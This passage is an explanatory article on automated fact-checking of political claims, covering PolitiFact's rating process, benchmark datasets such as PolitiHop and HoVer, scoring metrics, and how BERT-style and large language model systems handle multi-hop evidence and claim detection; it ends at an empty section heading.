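# Automated multi-hop fact-checking of political claims: what it can and cannot do against political misinformation

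## What political fact-checking is and what the machine is asked to do

Political fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement by a politician, party, pundit or social media account is true, and publishing a verdict with the reasons. The term "fact-checking" also refers to the older practice of magazines and newspapers checking their own articles before printing them. Political fact-checking developed in the United States in the early 2000s and spread to other countries over the following decade. Lucas Graves, a journalism scholar who has spent years observing fact-checkers, described a fact-check in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Fact-checking, trust and Election 2024* as "a little report card on the truth of something a politician says".

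In automated fact-checking, a computer program does some or all of that work. The program receives a claim, meaning a single statement that could be true or false, together with its speaker and date. It gathers evidence and returns a verdict such as true, half-true or false, usually with a short explanation. The main attraction is speed. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that one professional check takes several hours or days. PolitiFact, the American organisation whose verdicts much of this research uses, has an archive of more than 25,000 checks, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on using crowds to judge claims. That is roughly four a day since 2007. For comparison, PBS News' *A fact-checked guide to Trump's talking points and falsehoods at midterm rallies* (2026) uses more than two dozen entries to cover one speaker's favourite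 lines in one campaign.

### How a professional checker works

PolitiFact began in 2007 as a project of a Florida newspaper, now the Tampa Bay Times, and has belonged to the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, since 2018. Its staff search speeches, transcripts, advertisements and posts for statements worth checking. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) lists the questions they ask about a statement: whether it rests on a verifiable fact, whether it might mislead, whether it is significant or only a slip of the tongue, whether other people will repeat it, and whether an ordinary listener would wonder if it is true.

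So the archive is not a random sample of political speech. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, a later and fuller account of the method, adds that the staff try to check both parties without keeping count, but look more often at whichever party holds power and at people who repeatedly make misleading statements. This policy contributes to complaints of partisan bias. Because of it, the share of false verdicts in the archive does not measure how often politicians say false things, and a program trained on the archive learns from a selected set of claims.

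In *8 tips for fact checking from PolitiFact*, the PolitiFact editor Angie Drobnic Holan describes contacting the speaker's press secretary as soon as the research begins to ask for evidence, and again before publication to share the main findings. In between, the reporter reads what other fact-checkers have found, searches the web and databases, talks to experts and looks for original documents, such as a government report itself rather than a second-hand account of it. The speaker carries the burden of proof, and the rating depends on what people could know when the speaker made the statement.

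The reporter then proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor, who takes the piece to two more editors. The group asks whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements before. The three editors vote, and two votes decide the rating. PolitiFact publishes the article with a list of its sources, so that readers have the information they need to disagree.

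The ratings themselves form a six-point scale, the Truth-O-Meter.

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing important left out |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
| Half True | Accurate in part; omits important details or removes context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores facts that would change the impression |
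| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well |

Four of the six definitions depend on what the speaker left out. These are hard for a machine to apply because the omitted fact is not in the text it has to check. False and Pants on Fire are also hard to tell apart, because both mean the claim is inaccurate and they differ only in whether an editor finds it ridiculous.

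### What can and cannot be checked

Fact-checking does not cover opinions, and PolitiFact also allows politicians some hyperbole. Guo and colleagues give two examples of uncheckable statements. "Cubist art is beautiful" is subjective, and "I woke up at 7 am today" is factual, but nobody could collect the evidence to check it.

Researchers who want to test fact-checking programs accept a narrower range of claims than journalists do. Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, went through 221 statements that PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4 had already checked, and kept only 106. They excluded predictions, such as speculation about oil prices; claims of cause and effect, such as that a particular law produced a particular statistic; claims about whether a politician supports a policy; and statements whose verdict depended on material that was not online, such as a private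 conversation. They also excluded vague statements. For example, the charge that New Labour had "delivered a collapse in social mobility" cannot be judged without a definition of social mobility, and no agreed definition exists.

PolitiFact defines a promise as a statement about a future action or outcome that someone can later verify. It tracks promises on separate meters, with ratings such as Promise Kept, Compromise and Promise Broken, based on outcomes rather than effort. A pledge to cut a named tax by a named amount qualifies as a promise, but a pledge to "stand up for working families" is too vague to check against the record.

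In practice, the boundary between fact and opinion shifts. PolitiFact once rated Rick Perry's remark that Barack Obama "is a socialist" as Pants on Fire, which required treating a political label as a factual description. Critics say that checkers pick claims too close to opinion. Graves replies in a book passage quoted by a PolitiFact interviewer that the slide into interpretation "is really a problem of language and truth".

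### Half-truths and selective statistics

Outright inventions are often easy to check. Claims in the middle of the scale are harder, as an example in Vlachos and Riedel shows. George Osborne, then Britain's Chancellor, said that real household disposable income was rising. Channel 4 found that income had risen in the latest quarter on record, and that it was higher in 2012, the last full year, than in 2011. But it had fallen by 0.1 per cent over the latest two quarters, and the latest four quarters were down on the four before them. Channel 4 called the claim half-true. A program that found only the figure for the latest quarter would have answered "true", and one that found only the four-quarter comparison would have answered "false", though each could have cited a genuine official number.

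Speakers can also choose a time span to mislead on purpose, or at least to flatter themselves. Cuno-Booth (2026), in *Trump Uses Deceptive Chart in False Inflation Boast*, examined Donald Trump's statement that inflation had been lower than under any of the last ten presidents. The statement seemed to come from a chart that compared price growth over the first 18 months of Trump's second term with total price growth over other presidents' full four years. Prices had less than half as long to rise under Trump as under the others. What Trump said doesn't reveal this, so a checker has to find the chart, notice the two time spans and redo the comparison.

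*Beware of deception* (2023), which tries to detect half-truths automatically, defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would change its meaning. PolitiFact's definition does not include intent. This seems better suited to a machine, which can sometimes establish that a fact is missing but has little evidence of motive.

Compound statements add to the claims that fall between true and false. Bernie Sanders said in 2022 that the United States spends almost three times as much per person on health care as Britain and 50 per cent more than France. PolitiFact rated the whole statement Half True. In such cases, its rule is to examine each part and then judge the overall accuracy, with no formula for weighting the parts.

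### The automated version as a chain

The machine's job has six steps, and Guo and colleagues' opening example illustrates each one. In the first presidential debate of 2020, Trump said of manufacturing, "I brought back 700,000 jobs", and added that Obama and Biden had "brought back nothing".

1. Pick the claim. Someone, or some program, has to pull this sentence out of the transcript and decide that it is factual and worth the effort.
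2. Find evidence. The program needs manufacturing employment figures for both presidencies. Researchers call this step retrieval.
3. Combine the evidence. PolitiFact put the gain under Trump at about 450,000 before the pandemic, and the gain under Obama and Biden at 916,000 if the count starts with the recovery from the Great Recession. One figure settles half of the statement. The second needs an argument about the fair starting date, which PolitiFact supplied: leaving out the recession's losses is fair if the count for Trump also leaves out the pandemic's.
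4. Give a verdict. Here it was False.
5. Explain it, in a form that a reader can follow and check.
6. Deliver it, on a web page, in a chatbot's reply or in a note under a social media post.

Guo and colleagues divide this into three stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, which covers both verdict and justification. They leave out delivery. It is useful to separate combining the evidence from reaching a verdict because a program can fail at either step. It may have both job figures and compare them badly, or reach "False" after looking at only one.

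A large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, can now run most of the chain alone. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) has the model split a complex claim into smaller ones, then search for and summarise outside information. The model then reads the original claim, the sub-claims and the evidence together, and writes a justification and a verdict. The debate statement would split into a claim about Trump's record and a claim about Obama's, much as PolitiFact's rule on compound statements requires.

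The machine's task matches professional practice less closely than the chain suggests. Most tests start at step two, because their claims come from fact-checkers' archives. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), which collected 23,495 items from PolitiFact, acknowledges that having experts choose what to check makes the machine's task much simpler. The machine's verdict is also narrower, because many systems do not assess the evidence itself. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". Many tests also allow a program to answer that it lacks enough information. PolitiFact has no such rating, because it puts the burden of proof on the speaker.

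Vlachos and Riedel defined the task in 2014 as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context. They proposed to automate it by extracting statements, turning them into questions, finding answers and drawing a verdict from those, but their 106 statements were far too few to train a model. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, introduced the much larger LIAR dataset, which holds 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact with six labels. Wang's programs were given only the wording and details about the speaker, with no evidence, and the best chose the right label 27.4% of the time, against 20.8% for always guessing the most common one. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, added evidence but moved away from politics. Their annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, and programs had to return the sentences that support or refute each claim.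 Their own system gave the right label for 50.91% of claims, but its joint score, which also requires the right evidence, was only 31.87%. In the same year the Reuters Institute's *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking* judged that much of what human checkers do remained "far out of reach" for full automation. Large language models have since changed what researchers attempt. In one of the set-ups in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), the model receives a real political claim, summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles and the full six-point scale, and has to write a justification along with the label.

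### How to score a fact-checking program

Accuracy, the share of claims that get the right verdict, is the obvious measure, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a test has 200 claims, of which 150 are false, 30 are half-true and 20 are true. A program that answers "false" every time, without reading anything, has an accuracy of 75%.

Precision and recall expose it. For a given label, precision is the share of the program's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims deserving that label that the program gave it to. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are reasonably high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores across all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

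| Label | Claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 150 | 150/200 = 0.75 | 150/150 = 1.00 | 0.857 |
| Half-true | 30 | none given, scored as 0 | 0/30 = 0 | 0 |
| True | 20 | none given, scored as 0 | 0/20 = 0 | 0 |

The macro-F1 is (0.857 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 29%. These proportions are realistic. The test set of PolitiHop, a collection of PolitiFact claims with evidence attached, has 149 false, 30 half-true and 21 true claims, according to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022). An accuracy of 75% on this test is unimpressive because labelling every claim false would score about the same. Accuracy is a fairer guide on LIAR and FEVER, where the labels are close to balanced.

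Real systems can have the same problem. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used a GPT model to estimate how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, of which 1,958 were false or mostly false. Recall was 0.923 on that group and 0.522 on the true and mostly true claims. These figures imply an accuracy of about 89%, slightly worse than the 91% a program would get by always answering "false". The model's macro-F1 is much higher than that program's, at roughly 70% against 48%. But it still treated nearly half of the true and mostly true claims as misleading, which is the most worrying result for a tool that judges politicians in public.

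Macro-F1 ignores the order of the labels, so calling a true claim "half-true" lowers the score as much as calling it "false". Vlachos and Riedel had proposed treating the verdict as a position on a scale, which would make "false" the worse mistake.

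## Joining several pieces of evidence

To check George Osborne's statement that household income was rising, a fact-checker has to consider the latest quarter together with comparisons over longer periods. Researchers call a claim that requires combining evidence in this way multi-hop. Each step from one piece of evidence to the next is a hop, and a program that stops after the first hop can easily reach the wrong answer. The FEVER dataset offers little practice at this because most of its claims can be checked with one sentence of evidence.

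Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) were the first to study how to join several pieces of evidence to check real political claims, in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*. They built the PolitiHop dataset from PolitiFact's archive and tested whether a model designed to link sentences does better on it than one that processes each sentence separately.

### What PolitiHop contains

PolitiHop contains 500 claims, 300 for training and 200 for testing. Each comes with the PolitiFact article that checked it, which averages about 570 words or 28 sentences. An annotator read both, picked out sentences that together justify a verdict (an evidence set), and labeled the claim true, half-true or false. Each sentence in the set had to follow from the one before, so that the set alone would give a reader both the proof and an explanation. If an article justified its verdict in two independent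 ways, the annotator could mark two sets.

An evidence set in PolitiHop averages just under three sentences, and a test article has about four sets, counting both annotators' choices. One sentence is enough for only 24.8% of PolitiHop's claims, compared with 83.2% of FEVER's. PolitiHop's instructions probably widened this gap, because annotators had to sum up the whole article and give as much evidence as possible, which encourages longer sets.

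Agreement between annotators was moderate. Fleiss' kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.637 for the verdict, a little below FEVER's 0.684, and 0.437 for the choice of sentences. Annotators agreed less on longer articles. At first they could also answer "not enough evidence", but they rarely used this label and disagreed about when it applied, so the researchers dropped it and gave those claims one of the other three labels.

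One of the dataset's claims, which spread as a viral image, was that 20 million Chinese people had converted to Islam after it was proven that the coronavirus does not affect Muslims. It accompanied a video of a conversion ceremony. PolitiFact rated the claim false. The annotators marked two evidence sets in PolitiFact's article, which does contain two separate arguments.

The first argument is that the footage was online before the outbreak was reported. It was on Facebook by 26 May 2019 and appeared on YouTube on 7 November 2019, under a title about hundreds of people converting in the Philippines. The first report of the outbreak in Wuhan came on 31 December 2019. None of these facts contradicts the claim by itself, but the posting dates and the date of the outbreak together show that the video cannot be of people reacting to the virus. The YouTube title also indicates that the claim has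 the wrong country and number.

The second argument concerns immunity. The article states that Muslims can catch COVID-19. That statement is nearly enough on its own, but the article supports it with reports that Iran had become the second focal point of the spread and that the virus threatened inmates of China's prison camps for Muslims.

Neither argument shows how many Chinese people converted to Islam in early 2020. The first discredits the evidence for the claim, and the second refutes the reason the claim gives for the conversions. PolitiFact can still rate the claim false because it puts the burden of proof on the speaker. A program given only the sentences has to learn that convention from examples.

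### Two ways to read an article

The simpler model uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers commonly adapt to sorting and labelling text. It takes one sentence of the article at a time, together with the claim and the speaker's name, and produces two things: a probability for each verdict, and a weight for how much this sentence matters. The verdict for the whole claim is the weighted sum:

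P(verdict) = Σ (weight of sentence) × P(verdict, judging from that sentence alone)

The formula can only average predictions made from separate sentences, and for a multi-hop claim each of those predictions may be uninformative. In an invented example, the sentence about the Facebook post and the sentence about the Wuhan outbreak each give the model little information, so it assigns "false" a probability of 0.4 from each. The combined probability is then 0.4 whatever the weights, though someone who compared the dates would be almost certain of the verdict.

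The other model, Transformer-XH, starts from the same BERT readings but adds layers that update its representation of each sentence with information from the others, giving more weight to sentences it has learned to treat as relevant. Each layer corresponds to one hop. After the first, the representation of the sentence about the Facebook post can include the date of the outbreak, and after the second it can include information from a third sentence, passed on through the outbreak sentence. The standard version has three hop layers and then applies the same weighted sum as BERT.

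Both models also have to provide their evidence, and they return the six sentences with the highest weights. Six is the average number of sentences that one annotator marked.

Ostrowski and colleagues scored the verdict and the evidence separately and then together. Evidence F1 measures how well the six chosen sentences match those the annotators marked. The joint score, usually called the FEVER score after the dataset that introduced it, counts a claim as checked only if the verdict is right and the chosen sentences include at least one complete evidence set. A test claim usually has several such sets, but finding two sentences from a set of three does not count.

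### What the models achieved

The table gives results, in per cent, on the 200 test claims when the models received the full article. LIAR-PLUS is a larger collection that pairs PolitiFact claims with summaries extracted automatically from the articles.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Evidence F1 | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | none | 75.0 | 28.6 | – | – |
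| BERT | LIAR-PLUS | 76.0 | 57.0 | 32.9 | 13.0 |
| Transformer-XH | LIAR-PLUS | 79.5 | 56.3 | 30.3 | 12.0 |
| BERT | PolitiHop | 76.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 24.5 |
| Transformer-XH | PolitiHop | 75.5 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 23.5 |
| BERT | LIAR-PLUS, then PolitiHop | 79.5 | 57.8 | 45.1 | 23.5 |
| Transformer-XH | LIAR-PLUS, then PolitiHop | 80.5 | 57.3 | 47.2 | 24.5 |
| Transformer-XH | FEVER, LIAR-PLUS, then PolitiHop | 83.0 | 59.9 | 45.1 | 21.5 |
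| Human annotator | – | – | 76.3 | 52.4 | – |

The researchers treat Transformer-XH with LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop training as their best system. It gave the right verdict on 161 of 200 claims (80.5%), 11 more than answering "false" every time. Its joint score of 24.5 means that it returned both the right verdict and a complete set of evidence for 49 claims. The evidence was incomplete for the other 112 correct verdicts, about 70% of them.

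The joint score is a harsh measure, though, because people choose different sentences to justify the same verdict. For this reason, a human annotator reached an evidence F1 of only 52.4, not far above the model's 47.2. The gap was wider on verdicts, where the annotator's macro-F1 was 76.3 and the model's was 57.3.

The hop layers made little difference. BERT trained on PolitiHop alone, reading one sentence at a time, had the same joint score of 24.5. On the 141 examples set aside for tuning, Transformer-XH scored 38.3 and BERT 28.4, but on the test claims Transformer-XH led by only one point. Since each test claim is worth half a point and each model was trained only once, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

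The same caution applies to the FEVER result. Training first on FEVER raised accuracy to 83.0%, or five more correct verdicts, and cut the joint score to 21.5, or six fewer claims with a full evidence set. If the effect is real, the model learned something about verdicts from FEVER but nothing useful about finding evidence in a political article. Ostrowski and colleagues suggest that the texts are too different. On a scale where 0 means identical, they measured a distance of 0.278 between FEVER and PolitiHop, against 0.063 between LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop. PolitiHop also has several times as many sentences per claim, and FEVER has no "half-true" label.

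Two further experiments also used the full articles:

- Training Transformer-XH on verdicts alone, with no reward for picking the right sentences, gave an accuracy of 81.5% and a joint score of 13.0. So the accuracy hardly depended on whether the model had learned to find the evidence.
- Adding the position of each sentence in the article raised accuracy to 84.0% and the joint score to 26.5, the highest on the test claims for any model that read the full article. BERT gained nothing from the same information. PolitiFact's articles tend to build towards a conclusion, so a model that can relate sentences to one another may be able to use their order.

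The researchers also varied the number of hop layers from one to seven, using an easier version of the task. They removed most of the irrelevant sentences, so that each article had no more irrelevant sentences than evidence sentences. The joint scores are therefore higher and cannot be compared with the 24.5 above.

| Hop layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 79.5 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 76.5 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
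| Test joint score | 33.0 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 |
| Tuning joint score | 52.5 | 53.9 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

The six-layer model did best on the test claims but tied for last on the tuning examples, where the two-layer model did best. Ostrowski and colleagues conclude that more than one hop helps, but these figures support that only weakly, because one layer matched four and seven on the test joint score. Their suggestion that a model should choose the number of hops for each claim is more convincing. Attention in the three-layer model points the same way. Evidence sentences received only about 1.08 times the average attention and other sentences about 0.97 times, so the layers were mixing in nearly everything.

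Longer evidence sets were harder. Transformer-XH had a joint score of 74.4 on claims with one or two evidence sentences and 42.4 on claims with three or more, in a version of the tuning set where the irrelevant sentences came from other PolitiFact articles and shared a name with the evidence. Part of this drop comes from how the joint score is calculated, since finding every sentence in a long set is harder than finding one. But accuracy, which is calculated without using the length of the set, also fell from 76.8% to 66.1%.

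### The journalist had already joined the evidence

Every hop in PolitiHop stays within one article that a professional wrote to check the claim. The dataset leaves out the article's closing summary, but the remaining text is still the product of the work that automated checking is supposed to replace. A reporter had already found the Facebook post, looked up the date of the first report from Wuhan and decided that both mattered. The reporter had also compared the dates and written that both posts appeared online before the outbreak, so a model given that sentence doesn't need to link the two dates itself.

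The hop layers may have helped so little because journalists spell out the connections between pieces of evidence for their readers. This makes fact-checks a poor test of whether a machine can make those connections itself.

The annotators planned to check whether the original sources linked in each article contained the same evidence, but they did not collect enough comparisons to report a result. The PolitiHop data files include the source addresses for each sentence, so others could complete the check. The score of 24.5 is for picking the right sentences out of about 28, all of them relevant to the claim in some way. A program starting with only the claim would have to find them among millions of documents.

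### Claims that span several articles

*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) tests evidence retrieval on about 26,000 claims, each needing evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles. Its hop count is the number of articles required, so a "three-hop" claim in HoVer is different from a PolitiHop claim with three evidence sentences.

The way the claims were built makes the hops easy to see. Workers rewrote question-and-answer pairs from an existing dataset as claims. One claim was that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year, in a NASCAR series. Checking this takes the article on Carpentier and the article on the car. Other workers then replaced Carpentier's name with a description from a third article, calling him the rookie of the year in the 1997 CART season. Replacing the Ford Fusion with "the model of car Trevor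 Bayne drives" added a fourth article and, like the first replacement, removed a name that a search engine could have matched.

The workers and a language model altered the original claims to create unsupported ones, for example by swapping a name or making a statement more specific. It was hard to decide whether evidence refuted such a claim or only failed to support it. For example, evidence that the English director Christopher Nolan made a film with Christian Bale in 2010 does not refute the claim that Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, because Bale could have made another film that year. A second annotator matched the majority label only 63% of the time when "refuted" and "not enough information" were separate. Merging them into "not supported" raised the match to 90%, and HoVer uses the merged label. Political checkers face the same ambiguity whenever a speaker's description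 fits more than one event.

Keyword search becomes much less reliable as a claim requires more pieces of evidence. Jiang and colleagues retrieved the 100 Wikipedia articles that best matched the wording of each claim. These included every needed article for 80% of two-hop claims, 39% of three-hop claims and under 16% of four-hop claims. The last article in the chain often shares no distinctive word with the claim, so a program has to read the earlier articles to determine what to search for.

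The full system tested on HoVer, built from BERT models, gave the right verdict on 73.7% of the claims when it was trained on retrieved evidence, and on 81.2% in a separate test that gave it all the correct evidence. With no evidence, it still got 63.7% right from the wording alone, on a test where half of the claims were supported. The HoVer score requires the right verdict and at least one correct sentence from every needed article, which makes it looser than the FEVER score because it does not require complete evidence sets. The system's HoVer score was about 15%, compared with 81% for people on a sample of 100 claims.

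*EX-FEVER* (2023) added written explanations. Checking each of its 60,000 claims requires two or three linked Wikipedia articles, and an annotator wrote a short explanation for each claim with the minimum information needed from each article. One claim is that John Mayer is an American singer-songwriter whose debut EP was re-released on an American label owned by Sony Music Entertainment. The explanation links Mayer to the EP *Inside Wants Out*, the EP to Columbia Records, and Columbia to Sony.

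The test system retrieved articles, summarised them and based its verdict on the summary. With a retriever that worked hop by hop, it found exactly the right set of articles for 43.3% of the claims and gave the right verdict 73.3% of the time. With a retriever that scored each article separately, the figures were 32.4% and 67.7%. GEAR, a model that reasoned over a graph of the evidence, scored 58.9%, which was worse than plain BERT. It did not improve even when it received the annotators' explanations instead of the machine's summaries, which suggests that it was matching patterns and not following the chain of evidence.

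BERT reached 99.3% accuracy when it was trained and tested on the annotators' explanations. *EX-FEVER* takes this as a sign of the explanations' quality, but it could equally mean that they reveal the verdict. Explanations for refuted claims point out the mistake ("not 21 December 1975"), and some for unverifiable claims begin by stating that there is no information, so a model could learn the verdict from the phrasing. The researchers also trained a model on HoVer and tested it on EX-FEVER, where its accuracy was about 45%, although the two collections use the same encyclopedia and much the same method. This failure is worse than the one PolitiHop found with FEVER, and it suggests that a score on one collection is unlikely to be a good guide to performance on another.

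### Searching one hop at a time

If the second search depends on what the first one found, the obvious method is to add each new piece of evidence to the query and search again. Zheng, Li and colleagues report in *MRR-FV* that every added sentence brings irrelevant words, and the query drifts away from the claim. They measured the similarity between the query and the original claim, where 1 means identical in meaning. With this method, it fell from 0.85 at the first hop to 0.76 at the second and 0.71 at the third.

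MRR-FV uses a small language model, the query compressor, between hops to rewrite the claim and the evidence so far as one short query. The researchers trained it on queries from a larger language model, which also ranked alternative queries by how well they kept to the claim. A second model then writes the next piece of evidence word by word. At each word, it can choose only continuations that exist in the collection of candidate sentences, so it can't invent evidence. With the compressor, similarity at the third hop was 0.79.

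On FEVER, MRR-FV had an accuracy of 80.8% and a joint score of 78.3, compared with 50.9% and 31.9 for the dataset's first system in 2018. Almost all of its correct verdicts came with a full evidence set. The hop-by-hop search contributed little to the improvement, as expected when most claims need only one sentence of evidence. Without the search, accuracy was 79.7% and the joint score was 77.0.

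HoVer is a better test. On HoVer, MRR-FV's F1 for evidence stayed between 81 and 84 from two hops to four, whereas keyword search followed by BERT fell from 57 to 45. MRR-FV's macro-F1 for verdicts fell from 71.7 on two-hop claims to 65.1 on three-hop and 62.7 on four-hop claims. Some of this fall could come from errors in reasoning, and some from small gaps in the evidence that add up. A program that finds each needed article with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, would find both articles for 64% of two-hop claims and all four for 41% of four-hop claims.

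### What replaced these models

Large language models now do most of this work, though the first attempts were unimpressive. *EX-FEVER* gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) the correct documents, and its verdicts were right on 47.9% of claims, or 58.7% after it saw three worked examples. Accuracy rose to 64.9% when ChatGPT only broke each claim into a sequence of small questions and a smaller model answered them.

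Newer systems keep the planning and add checks. *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in several roles, called agents. For a HoVer claim, one step finds a description used in place of a name ("the Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season"), a second looks up who that is, and a third writes the name into the claim. The system then splits the claim into separate questions, answers each from the evidence and combines the answers into a verdict.

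Each step can introduce an error that later steps cannot correct. In one example from ReflectFact, an agent replaced the description "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with the title *War Dogs*. The claim was false because the film came out in a different year, and the replacement removed the wrong date. ReflectFact therefore has the model check each result against the whole fact-checking task and redo it if something is inconsistent. To check whether the model is relying on memory, ReflectFact also has it answer the same question with and without the evidence. If the answers match, the model may have ignored the evidence, so it has to answer again and quote the sentence that supports its answer.

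The table gives macro-F1 scores on HoVer from tests by Zhao and colleagues. DeBERTaV3-NLI is a BERT-type model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. GPT-4o-mini is a small commercial language model, and ReflectFact also runs on it.

| System | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-NLI | 73.9 | 63.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked directly | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| ReflectFact | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

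The older model is close to GPT-4o-mini on two-hop claims but falls to about the level of guessing on four-hop claims. GPT-4o-mini loses much less, and the checks add around five points. Since GPT-4o-mini is weak by the standards of late 2026, the best current models could probably score well above these results. The test supplied the correct evidence, which removes the hardest part of HoVer. Even so, invented facts caused most of the errors in a sample of 40 examples.

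More reasoning does not always improve accuracy. In *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model lay out its reasoning as a graph that runs from pieces of evidence through intermediate conclusions to a verdict. Accuracy on EX-FEVER rose as the chains grew longer, then fell. Asking a model for such a graph without further training often lowered its accuracy. Qwen3-14B, an open model, fell from 57.5% to 47.2% on two-hop HoVer claims. Bu and colleagues then trained a smaller model with rewards for reaching a correct verdict, using more evidence than intermediate conclusions, and keeping the reasoning to a moderate length. In their comparison of training methods, accuracy was about 75% with all the rewards and 64% without the one for length. Zheng and colleagues found that setting too many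 hops hurt MRR-FV as much as setting too few.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. All three studies test ProgramFC, an earlier method in which a language model writes a small program of checking steps. On two-hop HoVer claims, Zhao and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 76.3 for it, Zheng and colleagues report 70.3, and Bu and colleagues report an accuracy of 66.8%. The language models and the evidence supplied differ, so only comparisons within one study mean much.

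HoVer is now also used to test systems that do the searching themselves. *AgentGrad* (2026) tunes a system that writes queries, summarises the results and then decides, much like the agents that now search the web.

None of these newer systems was tested on statements by politicians. The test claims are about films, racing drivers and rock bands, and each hop in HoVer or EX-FEVER usually follows a link between two Wikipedia pages. Checking the claim about manufacturing jobs under Trump and Obama requires an argument about which starting date is fair, and no link provides that step.

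## Finding evidence on the open web

HoVer and EX-FEVER limit the search to Wikipedia, and PolitiHop limits it to a single article. The evidence for or against a politician's statement could be anywhere on the web. Before searching, a program has to choose which statement to check and what to ask about it.

### Spotting a claim worth checking

Most of the hundreds of sentences in a presidential debate are greetings, opinions, promises or other remarks that nobody needs to verify. Claim detection is the task of picking out the rest. Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, had language models score each sentence from 0 to 1. Their instructions give the highest scores to claims about society as a whole that involve numbers or studies, lower scores to isolated incidents and hearsay, and scores near the bottom to personal stories.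 Opinions, slogans and predictions do not count as check-worthy. Sentences that score above 0.5 go on to the next stage.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were tested on 2,740 statements from the 2016 US presidential debates, of which annotators had marked 725 as worth checking. Their weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of the two labels in proportion to how many statements carry each, were 0.84 and 0.83. A program that labels every statement as not worth checking scores about 0.62. On the check-worthy statements alone, the models' F1 scores were only 0.69 and 0.63. Some disagreement between the models and the annotators is probably unavoidable, because deciding what deserves a check is partly an editorial judgment.

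Running a large model over every sentence is too expensive for the start-up behind this research, so Amatya and colleagues also corrected the scores of smaller ones. For each new sentence, their method finds the most similar sentences that people have already labelled, works out the model's average error on them, and adjusts the new score by that amount. This raised the weighted F1 of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, from 0.57 to 0.76. The score for "President Obama said you keep your doctor, you keep your plan" rose from 0.10 to 0.80. But Gemma gave "I have no loans from Russia" only 0.30, and the correction lowered it further. Such a mistake matters more than a false alarm, which only wastes a search, because nobody will check a statement the program has dropped.

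### Turning a statement into questions

In January 2021, a Facebook post stated that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before President Biden ordered "all federal vehicles" to be electric. Checking the literal wording means finding out whether Pelosi made that purchase on that day and whether the order covers all federal vehicles. A program that checked only those two points would not examine the post's insinuation that she traded on inside information. PolitiFact found that Pelosi had reported transactions in Tesla stock, but that the post misrepresented both the purchases and Biden's policy to give a false impression of insider trading.

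Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) studied 1,200 complex claims from PolitiFact in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*. Annotators read the paragraph in which PolitiFact justifies its rating of each claim and wrote the yes-or-no questions that the paragraph answers. In a sample of 100 claims, the average claim had about two literal questions, which anyone could ask after reading the claim, and one implied question, which takes further knowledge. About three-quarters of the implied questions required expertise in a subject or familiarity with the background. Others concerned what the speaker was hinting at or whether a statistic supported the point. For example, the claim that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States raises the question of whether the rate per person is also the highest.

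Chen and colleagues then trained T5, a language model from Google, to write the questions. Given only the claim and its context, it produced 74% of the annotators' literal questions but 18% of the implied ones. When it also received PolitiFact's justification, the shares rose to 95% and 50%. Current models contain far more knowledge than T5 did, so they would probably produce more than 18% of the implied questions without the justification. But the comparison shows that a checker often needs some evidence before it can ask the right question, and Chen and colleagues concluded that a system has to alternate between searching and writing questions.

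Better questions also help programs find better evidence. The researchers had programs pick out the relevant paragraphs from a PolitiFact article of about 12 paragraphs. The program that used the questions best scored an F1 of 37 when it searched with the claim, 45 with T5's questions and 60 with the annotators' questions. People scored 69. But another program reached 41 with the claim alone, so the machine-written questions raised the best score by only about four points, even in a search confined to one article.

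### Searching, reading and searching again

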